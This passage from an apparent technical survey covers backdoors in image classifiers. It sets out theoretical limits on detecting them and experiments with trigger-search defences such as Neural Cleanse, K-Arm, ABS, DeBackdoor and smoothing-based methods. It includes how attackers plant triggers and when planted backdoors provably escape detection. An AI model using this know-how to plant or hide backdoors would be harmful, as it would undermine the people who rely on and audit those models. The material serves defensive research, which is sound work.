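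But their backdoor does the opposite of a normal trigger. Adding the secret vector changes the input a lot but barely changes the output, so a search for patches that change the label would not target it. Exhaustive search could find such a vector in principle, but this would not be evidence of tampering, because models of this type without a backdoor also have pairs of distant inputs with nearly equal outputs.

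For ordinary trained classifiers, the question is still open. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) gives a formal proof in an idealised setting and experiments on modern networks, but does not fully prove white-box undetectability. Such a proof would probably need a mathematical description of how the weights of trained networks are distributed, which nobody has. In the paper's attack, the attacker plants the backdoor in the weights and then finds the trigger by optimisation. Like a defender looking for the trigger, the attacker searches for an input change, but has the advantage of knowing what was planted.

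### Recognising a trigger in a given image

A defender who monitors a model in use has an easier task than one who searches it, because the attacker must eventually show the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
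2. Chance draws one input x* from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The random draw in step 2 is essential. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could make f the unusual one and f* the normal one, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was backdoored.

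With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max( ½ , 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor and VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defence works by relearning. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect model, fits a new function to them and compares the two on the given input. If ε is small enough, the sample probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the new function tends to give the original answer at x* and the disagreement exposes the trigger. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

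The general defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions, and that defending can be easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how deep in the tree the given input lands, because an unusually deep leaf is suspicious. But no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size logical circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Large neural networks can compute such circuits, so it is hard to see how an efficient guarantee could cover all networks.

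Even a perfect recogniser would not give the defender a search method. It accepts or rejects one input at a time, and its answer on an untriggered image does not show which pixels to change. The trigger in the game is also one complete input, whereas a patch works on many images. But a single recognised example of a patch would be very useful, because the defender could cut out the patch and test it on other images.

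### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Even with unlimited computing time, a detector may be unable to tell a planted trigger from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures leaned towards "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture from another class. But the data could have included correctly labelled cats in hats anyway. They also point out that adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes ImageNet models towards "tennis ball", although nobody altered the data.

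Whether a trigger such as a hat is a backdoor depends on who put it in the data and why. If an attacker and an innocent photographer could supply the same images, they could also produce the same model, and no examination of that model could show which of them supplied the images. This limits detection but not functional recovery, because a search might still find the hat even though it couldn't establish that an attacker planted it.

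Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. For instance, Wang and colleagues' search assumes that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat may be too large. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) use a statistical argument to reach a similar conclusion in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They prove that no detector can work without knowledge of the attacker's methods unless inputs can take very few values, though they note that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios.

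Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on images with the feature changes when one more such image is added to the training set. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. They prove that, given this assumption and an accurate enough estimate of each training image's influence, the set of poisoned images is the only solution to a certain optimisation problem.

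They tested the assumption in eight poisoning set-ups on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each. In seven of them, estimated strength ranked poisoned images above clean ones at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, the figure was only 60.9%, because so many training images carried the trigger that adding more no longer changed the output, which left the measured strength close to zero. Training on smaller subsets raised the figure to 99.3%. These rankings used the true list of poisoned images to define the feature. The practical algorithm, which lacked the list, scored between 74.4% and 95.5%. It also needs the training set, which a defender with only the finished model doesn't have.

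### When a backdoor can exist

A model can only have a backdoor if it has spare capacity to learn one. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalises this as memorisation capacity, which depends on the type of classifier and the correct labelling of the normal data. It is the largest number of separate sets of abnormal inputs to which a classifier of that type can give arbitrary labels, one per set, while still labelling normal data correctly. If the sets must consist of images carrying a permitted trigger, a poisoning attack can succeed in the paper's framework if and only if this capacity is at least one. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

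If normal images have d pixels but vary in only s independent directions, a linear classifier's capacity is at least d − s. For example, if 16 corner pixels are black in every training image, as in parts of MNIST, their weights can take any value without changing how the classifier labels those images, so the capacity is at least 16. When normal data fill a whole convex region, certain linear classifiers have no capacity left and the attack is impossible. Modern image networks have a lot of spare capacity, so this condition rarely protects them. The condition also doesn't show whether a particular model contains a backdoor or where to search for one.

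Manoj and Blum prove that a learner who uses adversarial training against every permitted trigger will, with high probability, either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or find that the training data do not fit and reject them as corrupted. Roughly, this happens because robustness on clean images requires the classifier to label a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign, while the poisoned images require it to use a different label. In their MNIST trials, the adversarial training loss rose with the share of poisoned images.

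The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The learner must know a set of changes that includes the attacker's trigger, have enough data, and be able to minimise the worst-case loss over that set, which may be computationally infeasible. The poisoned images must also carry wrong labels. Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training strengthened a sticker backdoor, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because all their stickered images had correct labels. Like Khaddaj and colleagues' method, this test needs the training data.

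### From the worst case to poisoned training

The impossibility proofs let the attacker choose the hardest case. An attacker who only poisons data has less control, because they supply the images and labels but ordinary training determines how the network recognises the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably be detectable, because existing statistical defences pick up traces of it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, although they find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in some looser sense. The tolerance that Zhu and colleagues measured also suggests that ordinary training does not produce a cryptographic check, which would reject a trigger with a single wrong bit.

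The proofs therefore matter more when the attacker is a contractor who delivers finished weights than when it is someone who slips pictures into a data set. Gu and colleagues' contractor used only poisoned training, but a contractor could also build a check into the network by hand.

Defenders have no comparable guarantee, because none of these works proves that gradient search will find a patch planted by ordinary poisoning. The impossibility theorems don't establish how often the search fails, since they would hold whether it failed on one poisoned model in a million or on nine in ten.

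## Experiments with searches redesigned for triggers

Researchers have planted trigger patches and then searched for them to measure how often a search succeeds. Most of these searches follow the same gradient as PGD, but they penalise the area a change covers instead of limiting how much each pixel can change.

### The mask and the pattern

In Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues describe a trigger with two unknowns. The pattern p is a colour image of the same size as the input. The mask m has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and this number sets how much of the pattern shows there:

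x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, where m is 1 the pattern replaces it, and where m is 0.1 the result is nine parts original to one part pattern. The mask of a real patch contains only zeros and ones, but a gradient search needs values that it can change gradually. For each class t, the search then solves

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ L(x′ᵢ, t) + λ·‖m‖₁ over m and p

The last term adds up the mask's values, so a solid patch of 16 pixels has size 16. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern kept sending more than 99% of the clean images to class t.

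The mask can help find a trigger whose position is unknown. If the mask starts partly open everywhere, one backward pass tests every position at once, and the penalty then closes the mask wherever the pattern contributes little. This works only if the faint, spread-out pattern changes the backdoor's response. The strict nine-pixel detector (τ = 4) would not respond to such a pattern, so the mask would close over the trigger as readily as over any other part of the image.

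The search returns a candidate trigger for every class, so Wang and colleagues detect backdoors by comparing the sizes of the masks. The planted trigger already sends every image to the target class, so the smallest change that does this can be no larger than the trigger. For other classes, the change has to overcome ordinary differences, such as those between a stop sign and a speed-limit sign, which usually takes a larger mask.

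### The outlier test

Wang and colleagues decide whether a mask is suspiciously small by comparing its size with the median size across classes. Suppose that a ten-class model gives masks of size 100, 95, 90, 88, 85, 84, 80, 78, 75 and 20. The median size is 84.5, and the median distance from it is 6.0. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives 8.9, which estimates the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The smallest mask is 64.5 below the median, so its class has an anomaly index of 64.5/8.9, or about 7.3. The test flags this class because the index is above the threshold of 2. It doesn't flag the class with size 75, whose index is only 1.1, and it ignores unusually large masks.

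Because the test relies on medians, it is robust to one odd value but not to many. If five of the ten classes had masks of size 20 and the others kept the five largest sizes above, the median would fall to 52.5 and the index of each backdoored class to 0.7. Wang and colleagues saw the same weakness in a classifier of 43 German traffic signs. When they backdoored more than eight classes, it was very hard to identify those classes with the test, although the search still recovered the right patch for each.

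The threshold is also loose when there are many classes. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. That would be 29 of the face recogniser's 1,283 classes, so its 23 false alarms are not surprising. However, no class crossed the threshold in the clean version of that model, so the sizes evidently don't follow a normal distribution very closely.

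### What Neural Cleanse found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and a clean counterpart for each. Four were backdoored by poisoning, with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger, and the other two were face recognisers backdoored with the Trojan Attack. Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. In five of the six backdoored models, the test flagged at most one wrong class. The test therefore correctly classified every model as backdoored or clean, though the set was small and the triggers were fairly simple.

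The trigger's size affected detection more than its shape or colours did. The method still detected squares of randomly coloured pixels in all four poisoned tasks, and triangles and checkerboards in the traffic-sign model. But in the traffic-sign model it missed white squares larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, because their masks were no longer smaller than those of the other classes. The limit was 18% of the image for MNIST and 39% for the 1,283-class face recogniser. Having more classes seems to help, since the uninfected classes then need larger changes.

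The recovered patches matched the planted ones to very different degrees:

| Model | Size of planted mask | Size of recovered mask | Recovered as share of planted | Same place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.0 | 75% | Yes |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 92% | Yes |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 91% | Yes |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 | 30% | Yes |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311 | 9% | No |
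| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 16% | No |

The search found the right corner in all four poisoned models without being given the position, which is good evidence that a gradient search can locate a small hidden patch. It recovered the shape and colour less accurately. In the models that take colour images, many recovered pixels were not white, although the planted squares were. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network never learned the exact colour and outline, and that the penalty removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need. The second reason follows from the method, because a search for the smallest working pattern will return part of a trigger whenever that part is enough.

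They also retrained the models, which tests more directly whether the recovered pattern works like the planted trigger. They stamped the recovered pattern on a fifth of the retraining images, kept the correct labels and trained for one pass. In the four poisoned models, the planted trigger's success rate fell from above 97% to below 7%. Retraining on clean images alone left it above 93%. Training the models to ignore the recovered pattern also made them ignore the planted one, so the two must work mostly through the same mechanism.

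The evidence is weaker for the Trojan Attack models, because clean retraining alone reduced the planted trigger's success to 11% in one and to zero in the other. Removing neurons separated the recovered pattern from the planted trigger more clearly, and showed that the recovered pattern used only part of the backdoor. When Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons that the recovered pattern activated most in the square-trigger model, its success rate dropped to about 10%, but the planted trigger still worked 87% of the time.

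A single run can also miss triggers. Wang and colleagues planted nine identical white squares in the traffic-sign model, each in a different position and all targeting the same class. One run found only one. They needed three rounds of searching and retraining to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%.

### Why the mask and the pattern get in each other's way

Searching for m and p together is harder than searching for either one alone. Let g be the gradient of the loss at a pixel of the changed image x′. The chain rule gives

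gradient for the mask = g·(p − x)

gradient for the pattern = g·m

plus λ for the mask, from the penalty. With a colour image, the mask gradient is the sum over the three colours. Each unknown therefore scales the other's gradient. A pattern under a nearly closed mask hardly moves, and the mask opens only if the pattern there is already on the right side of the original pixel.

For example, a pixel might be 0.2 in the image and need to be 1 in the trigger. If the pattern p is currently 0.25, the mask m is 0.01, g is −2 and λ is 0.15, then the mask's total gradient is −2 × 0.05 + 0.15 = +0.05, so descent lowers m. The pattern's gradient is −2 × 0.01 = −0.02, so p rises slowly. With a step size of 0.1 and a constant g, m reaches zero at the third step, when p has risen only to 0.253. Neither changes after that. If p had started at 1, the mask's gradient would have been −1.45 and m would have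 risen quickly.

This calculation uses plain gradient descent. Wang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a small m slows changes to the pattern less than the example suggests. But Adam can't change the sign of p − x or restore a gradient that has reached zero. The coupling makes the search unreliable, but it can still succeed, as the results on white squares show.

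### Later methods that kept the mask

Most later methods built on the mask and pattern and tried to fix other weaknesses. *TABOR* (2019) adds penalties that steer the search away from implausible triggers, and a measure of trigger quality meant to reduce false alarms. It reports that Neural Cleanse fails almost completely when the trigger's size, shape and location vary. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' own tests of Neural Cleanse, in which various shapes and fairly large squares caused few problems. However, most of the triggers in those tests were in one corner, and each group tested its own method on models it had backdoored itself.

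Another prior favors masks that form one connected region, as a sticker does, because gradient searches often return scattered pixels. The number of separate regions is a whole number and has no useful gradient, but persistent homology, a branch of mathematics, provides a substitute. For example, a mask might have two peaks, of heights 0.9 and 0.6, with a valley of 0.1 between them. As a threshold falls from 1, the pixels above it form one region at 0.9 and a second at 0.6, and the two merge at 0.1. The second region therefore lasts for 0.5. The search can gradually reduce this value by lowering the second peak or raising the valley, until only one region remains.

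The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme that ran contests in backdoor detection, describes a search called TopoTrigger that uses a prior favouring compact patterns. TopoTrigger also runs several rounds and rewards each for finding a different candidate. Removing either the prior or this reward made detection worse. The prior should help most with patches, but it complicates faithful recovery, because a compact result is then only weak evidence that the attacker's trigger was compact.

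The search is also slow. Wang and colleagues estimated that a full search of every class could take up to 17 days for the Trojan Attack models, which have 2,622 classes. They noticed that the first few steps find a rough solution and the rest refine it, so they stopped early, kept the 100 classes with the smallest masks and ran the full search only on those and on a random sample for comparison. For the 1,283-class recogniser, this cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still flagged the right class.

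The saving becomes essential when a backdoor affects only one source class, because the defender then has to search pairs of classes. With 1,283 classes there are about 1.6 million pairs, which would take around nine months at the same 14.6 seconds each. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of many slot machines to keep playing. The classes are the machines, and the scanner spends most of its steps on those that look promising so far. This makes a large search practical, but it relies on early progress. If a backdoor has a very small effective radius, the search makes no visible progress until it is very close, so the scanner could pass over it in the first rounds in favor of ordinary classes.

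*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) moves the first part of the search inside the network. It raises the output of one neuron at a time and measures how the class scores change. It flags any neuron that strongly raises one class's score whatever the input image, then searches for an input pattern that activates that neuron. The paper reports detecting over 90% of backdoored models in most settings, with only one clean image per class.

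The nine-pixel detector shows why this could help. With τ = 4, forcing up the unit's output raises the target class's score even though the searcher knows none of the trigger's pixels. The unit's sum z before the threshold also has a clear gradient at all nine pixels, so maximising z instead of the class score would lead to the checkerboard. In a deeper network, inactive units in earlier layers could still block the gradient. The method also assumes that a few neurons carry the backdoor, but an attacker who controls training could spread it over many.

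### Replacing the mask

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) removed the mask used in Neural Cleanse, which tends to leave many mask values between 0 and 0.1. In one CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse's pattern for turning planes into dogs changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them faintly, and worked on 66% of test images. The success rate dropped quickly when the pattern was cut to about 150 pixels, so the pattern depended on faint changes spread over the image. In this respect, it resembled an ordinary adversarial perturbation more than a patch.

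Their method gives each pixel two free numbers in each colour, a for brightening and b for darkening. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the changed image is

x′ = clip( x + ½(tanh a + 1) − ½(tanh b + 1) )

where clip returns any value outside the range to 0 or 1. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. When a is very negative the first term is close to 0 and the pixel doesn't brighten, and when a is very positive the term is close to 1 and the pixel becomes as bright as possible. The second term works the same way for darkening. A penalty adds up gentler versions of the same terms, ½(tanh(a/10) + 1) and ½(tanh(b/10) + 1), taking the largest of the three colours at each pixel, so the search pays for every pixel it changes.

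The two terms are necessary because they put "no change" on a flat part of both curves, where a pixel can stay. A single tanh could cover both brightening and darkening, with 0 meaning no change, but tanh is steepest at 0, so the search would keep moving pixels away from 0 until they settled at full white or full black. When Tao and colleagues used a single variable instead, the search for the plane-to-dog trigger changed all 1,024 pixels, compared with about 39 for the full method.

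This formula never multiplies two unknowns together, so a wrong pattern value can no longer push a mask toward zero. Tao and colleagues plotted the loss along two random directions around a solution. The surface for Neural Cleanse had several separate dips, while the surface for their method sloped down into one valley. The plots fit the derivation, though a two-dimensional slice can miss most of the structure of a loss surface with thousands of dimensions. The flat ends of tanh are a drawback, since a pixel far out on one of them also has a very small gradient and recovers slowly.

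The formula can reproduce a black-and-white patch exactly, because full brightening or darkening sets a pixel to 1 or 0 in every image. It cannot exactly reproduce a mid-grey patch, because adding a fixed amount to different images gives different greys. The search will tend to return saturated colours whatever colours the attacker used.

### Against adapted adversarial attacks

Tao and colleagues compared the two trigger searches with two adversarial attacks that they had adapted to work on sets of images. One was Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, now optimising a single pattern over many images and dropping the least useful pixels after each round. The other was a targeted universal perturbation with an L∞ limit of 8/255. They ran all four on a clean ImageNet model, using 50 images for each search, and tried to turn two source classes into four target classes each. The averages over those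 eight pairs, calculated from the individual results, are:

| Method | Pixels changed, of 50,176 | Success on new images | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Carlini-Wagner | 1,605 | 1% | 968 |
| Universal perturbation | 50,174 | 6% | 22 |
| Neural Cleanse | 26,473 | 42% | 9 |
| Tao and colleagues | 578 | 62% | 4 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack had to reach a 90% success rate on the 50 images used in the search, so its 1% rate on new images suggests that it overfitted to those 50. Tao and colleagues point to how the attack removes pixels as a cause. Each removal is final, so an early mistake stays in the pattern. The attack is also slow, taking about 16 hours per trigger.

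The gap was much narrower on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner patterns were on average 17% larger than the new method's, their success rates were 28% lower, and the search took about 11 times as long. An adversarial attack adapted to many images can therefore find small, effective patterns when the images are small.

The L∞ limit on the universal perturbation does not penalise changing more pixels, so the high pixel count in the table reflects the limit more than the optimiser. The low success rate is more informative, though a looser limit might have raised it.

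In all eight pairs, the searches looked for natural triggers in a clean model, so the comparison shows which method finds small, effective patterns, not which one finds an attacker's patch. For natural triggers, Tao and colleagues could speed up the search by replacing tanh with a linear function in the formula for x′, and the patterns were just as good. For planted triggers, they had to go back to the smoother tanh. They suspect that poisoning makes a network's decision boundaries more complicated, which creates more local minima where a search can get stuck.

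Tao and colleagues tested their search for planted patches on 300 models from the TrojAI contests, half of them clean. Replacing the optimiser inside the K-Arm scanner with their own raised the scanner's accuracy by 2% from about 90%. In two example backdoored models, their search returned patterns of 86 and 351 pixels, while Neural Cleanse returned patterns of 381 and 616. Detection therefore improved much less than pattern size did. That makes sense if detection depends mainly on ranking the classes correctly, which a cruder search can often do. The contest's organisers trained the models with triggers in random places, so the position of a recovered pattern is weak evidence of whether the search found the real trigger.

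### Searching without gradients

If the mask causes trouble because it makes a yes-or-no choice gradual, a search can instead keep the choice discrete and give up the gradient. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) does this for a defender who can run a model but can't see its weights. Its search for patches uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random patch and repeatedly changes a pixel, the shape or the position. It keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, often at first and then less and less, which helps it get past local dips in the score.

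The plain attack success rate makes a poor score, because a slightly better patch may not change the label of any image. Popovic and colleagues smooth it. For each image they take δ, the probability of the target class minus that of its strongest rival, and average

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

over the images, where λ now sets how closely the curve approximates a yes-or-no count. They found that 32 images and 10,000 steps were enough, which took about a minute per class on a graphics processor. They call a model backdoored if any patch scores above 95%, so they don't need to compare classes with each other.

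The experiments tested several earlier methods on models with patch triggers. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected, first for backdoors that work on images from every class, then for those that work on images from only one source class.

| Images | ABS, all classes | Neural Cleanse, all classes | DeBackdoor, all classes | Neural Cleanse, one source | DeBackdoor, one source |
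|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37% | 90% | 100% | 7% | 88% |
| German traffic signs | 56% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 67% | 75% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| MNIST | 71% | 83% | 100% | 23% | 100% |

No method raised false alarms on more than 5% of clean models. Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for the older methods from another paper, so not all the results come from new runs under the same conditions. The figures for ABS are far below the 90% that Liu and colleagues reported, which suggests that its success depends on how the attacker trained the model. Neural Cleanse fails on backdoors with one source class mainly because it averages over images from every class. Wang and colleagues had already proposed searching pairs of classes for this reason, but the table has no results for that version.

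The high detection rates of such a simple search also support Zhu and colleagues' finding that common backdoors tolerate considerable changes to their triggers. In the nine-pixel example with τ = 4, only one of 460,800 candidates activates the detector, so 10,000 steps would find it about 2% of the time. Annealing can do much better only if partly correct patches already raise the score. The convergence proofs that Popovic and colleagues cite for simulated annealing explain less about these rates, because they apply when the search has enough steps, and nobody knows whether 10,000 is enough for a given model.

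Popovic and colleagues also compared the texture of recovered and planted patches in 500 backdoored models from a public contest, using a similarity score that is 1 for the same texture and 0 for an unrelated one. The average was 0.84 on MNIST but between 0.02 and 0.04 on the two CIFAR data sets and the traffic signs, barely above the score of a random texture. Yet the recovered patches usually had a higher success rate than the planted ones. Qiao and colleagues had seen the same thing with gradient search on 3 × 3 triggers, so the mismatch probably occurs because the backdoors also respond to other patterns, not because of the search method.

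Scoring by success alone can mislead when the search may use a large patch, because the patch can cover the object in the picture and succeed on a clean model too. This happened with MNIST digits in the contest models, where some planted patches were 10 × 10 pixels in a 28 × 28 image. The defender has to choose a size limit that allows the attacker's patch but prevents the search from covering the object.

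### When the search has the wrong objective

All these methods assume that a trigger sends images to a particular class. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Backdoor*, built models that break this assumption. They wanted to make stolen models useless, so they trained networks to classify correctly only when the image carries a 3 × 3 trigger derived from the owner's hardware. For images without the trigger, they trained the networks on random wrong labels. A CIFAR-10 model trained this way was right 94.1% of the time with the trigger and 6.0% without it.

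Neural Cleanse gave this model an anomaly index of 1.3, below the threshold. The best pattern it found raised accuracy to 31%, and the best from Tao and colleagues' method raised it to 35%. These patterns must have partly unlocked the model, because a pattern that sent every image to one class would be right only 10% of the time. But neither search was designed to restore correct answers.

Yang and colleagues then changed one thing. They kept the mask, the pattern and the size penalty, and replaced the target class t with the correct label of each image:

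minimise (1/n) Σᵢ L(x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + λ·‖m‖₁ over m and p

In the CIFAR-10 model, this search found a pattern with a mask of size 3.71, compared with 9 for the planted trigger, and it restored nearly all of the accuracy (the paper gives both 91.8% and 94.3%). Yang and colleagues tried four network architectures on four data sets. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, the recovered pattern came within four percentage points of the planted trigger every time. Gradient search could reach a small working pattern there, so the original searches had failed because of their objective.

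Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, was harder. One network reached 53% accuracy with the planted trigger but 14% with the recovered pattern, and another reached 38% and 9%. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference. They used labelled test images for the search and also measured accuracy on test images, so someone with only a few images might do worse.

Yang and colleagues also trained versions of the model on images with heavy random noise, to make small changes to the input less effective. On CIFAR-10, the recovered pattern then gave no benefit, with accuracy of 14.2% compared with 14.3% for plain images. The noise also reduced the owner's accuracy with the planted trigger, to 78.5%. The paper attributes the result to the failure of the same pattern that had worked before, so it is unclear whether a new search on the noise-trained model would have found a different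 one.

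## Experiments that turn adversarial attacks into trigger searches

Other researchers have left the attack almost unchanged, without adding a mask or an area penalty. They run PGD, or something close to it, with an ordinary norm limit, and then check whether the change it finds for some images also works on others. Tao and colleagues got discouraging results when they tried adapted adversarial attacks, but they used a clean model. In a backdoored model, at least one change works on nearly every image, and an ordinary attack might find it.

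### Testing whether a change carries over

The simplest version adds nothing to the search. Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, ran untargeted PGD on each of n clean images separately. They then added every resulting change to all n images and counted how often the label changed:

fool rate = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ f(xᵢ + δⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ) ]

Here δⱼ is the change that PGD found for image j, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. 100 images give 10,000 trials. A related measure, fool concentration, is the share of all trials that end in the most common new class. A backdoor should raise fool concentration because it pulls images towards a single target.

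The experiments used small networks trained on Fashion MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pictures of clothes, and a version of PGD that tends to change only a few pixels. A clean convolutional network had a fool rate of 0.08 and a fool concentration of 0.02. The same kind of network with a checkerboard backdoor had a fool rate of 0.30 and a fool concentration of 0.15, meaning that 15% of the trials ended in the most common new class. Most of the changes therefore made poor triggers, but the contrast with the clean network was clear. Across 40 networks with four kinds of trigger, fool concentration separated backdoored from clean models with an AUC of 96%.

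On models from the first three TrojAI rounds, the AUC for coloured polygon patches was between 87% and 90%. The score needs calibration on models already known to be clean or backdoored, although one of each was enough for an AUC above 80%. When Huster and Ekwedike calibrated on one round and tested on another, the AUC ranged from 68% to 88%. They also searched for polygon backdoors using a small filter applied to the whole image, and still got an AUC above 70%. Such a filter doesn't look like a polygon, so the search detected backdoors without recovering their actual triggers.

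Example models are unnecessary if the threshold can be fixed in advance. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, derived such a threshold for classifiers with only two classes, where Neural Cleanse has too few masks to compare. They take two random images, X and Y, from one class and search for the smallest change that flips the label of X. They suggest Carlini and Wagner's attack, among others, for this search. The expected transferability is the probability that a change found for X also flips the label of Y.

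Let M be the probability that the changes carry over in both directions, and N the probability that they carry over in neither. In the remaining cases the carry-over goes one way, and by symmetry it goes from X to Y half the time. The expected transferability is therefore

M + (1 − M − N)/2 = ½ + ½(M − N)

which exceeds ½ exactly when M is larger than N. In a clean model, a change that flips many images usually has to be much larger than one that flips a single image, so N should be above ½. In a backdoored model, the trigger may be close to the smallest change for both images, which makes M large.

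That last step suits a faint trigger better than a patch. Turning a 4 × 4 black corner white is a change with an L2 size of 4. If an image has a smaller adversarial change, a search for the smallest change will find that one instead of the patch. Xiang and colleagues obtain the same threshold for patches, but only by measuring the area of a mask, which is a return to the kind of search that Wang and colleagues designed.

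### Smoothing the classifier

Another way to help PGD is to change the model it attacks. Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier whose answer is the class that f gives most often when random noise is added to the image. A search needs a gradient, so it uses the average probabilities over N noisy copies:

G(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ F(x + nᵢ)

Each entry of nᵢ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the noise level. Ordinary networks are bad at recognising very noisy images, so many researchers pass the noisy copy through a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, before giving it to the classifier.

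A smoothed classifier's prediction provably stays the same under any change below a certain L2 size, if f is reliable enough on the noisy copies. PGD must therefore make larger changes to alter the prediction. Earlier researchers had found that changes that fool such robust classifiers look to people like features of the new class. A likely reason is that a change has to work on most of the noisy copies. The noise hides faint pixel patterns but not a strong coloured region.

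Smoothing can also restore a zero gradient, such as that of the strict nine-pixel detector (τ = 4) on a grey image. Noise of level σ on every pixel adds noise of 3σ to the detector's sum z, so some noisy copies activate the unit by accident. The gradient of the average output at each trigger pixel is then plus or minus the share of copies that do so:

| Noise level σ | Share of noisy grey images that activate the detector |
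|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 650,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 12 in 100 |

At σ = 1, the noise in about two of 16 copies would by chance resemble the checkerboard closely enough to give PGD a gradient toward it. A denoiser would probably erase these accidental checkerboards before they reached the unit. It would help keep PGD from following faint patterns, but it would not help PGD find a small, strict detector.

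### Triggers cut out by hand

*Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) combined smoothing, a denoiser and human judgement. The researchers ran 100 steps of untargeted PGD on the smoothed classifier, with σ = 1 and an L2 limit of 20 or 60. With backdoored models, the resulting images often contained dense spots of colour. The researchers cut out a spot, or made a plain square in its colour, and pasted this 30 × 30 patch onto other images.

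They planted a multicoloured 30 × 30 square in six ImageNet models, three with two classes and three with five. The hand-cut patches had attack success rates of 68% to 99.8%, and in every model they beat the planted trigger, by 4 to 17 percentage points. Triggers generated by Qiao and colleagues' method reached 36% to 65% on the same models. At least one of the figures for hand-cut patches is the best of several attempts, so the margins are somewhat inflated. On TrojAI models with polygon triggers, 20 from each round, the average success rate fell from 99% in the practice round to 82% in round 3, as the backdoors became more complex.

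An effective patch could have been an ordinary adversarial patch, like those Brown and colleagues made, which needs no backdoor. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on clean models. The patches caused few errors in clean ImageNet models, which suggests that the effective patches for backdoored models worked through the backdoor. The evidence from two clean TrojAI models is weaker, because the researchers report only that these models classified more than half of the patched images correctly.

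In a user study of what the smoothing contributed, fifteen people with a computer science background, none familiar with backdoors, each judged 50 TrojAI models. Five used pictures from the smoothed classifier, five used pictures from PGD on the original classifier, and five used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the model's answer. The first two groups could also cut patches from their pictures and test them on the model.

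| Pictures used | Models judged correctly | Success of the patches on backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the smoothed classifier | 89% | 97% |
| PGD on the original classifier | 68% | 80% |
| Saliency maps | 52% | – |

Patches cut at random from the smoothed pictures succeeded only 8% of the time, whereas people who chose what to cut and could test their choices succeeded 80% of the time without smoothing. Human choice, helped by testing, therefore mattered more than smoothing for functional recovery. Smoothing made a larger difference to detection. However, the groups were very small, and the models came from the easiest round.

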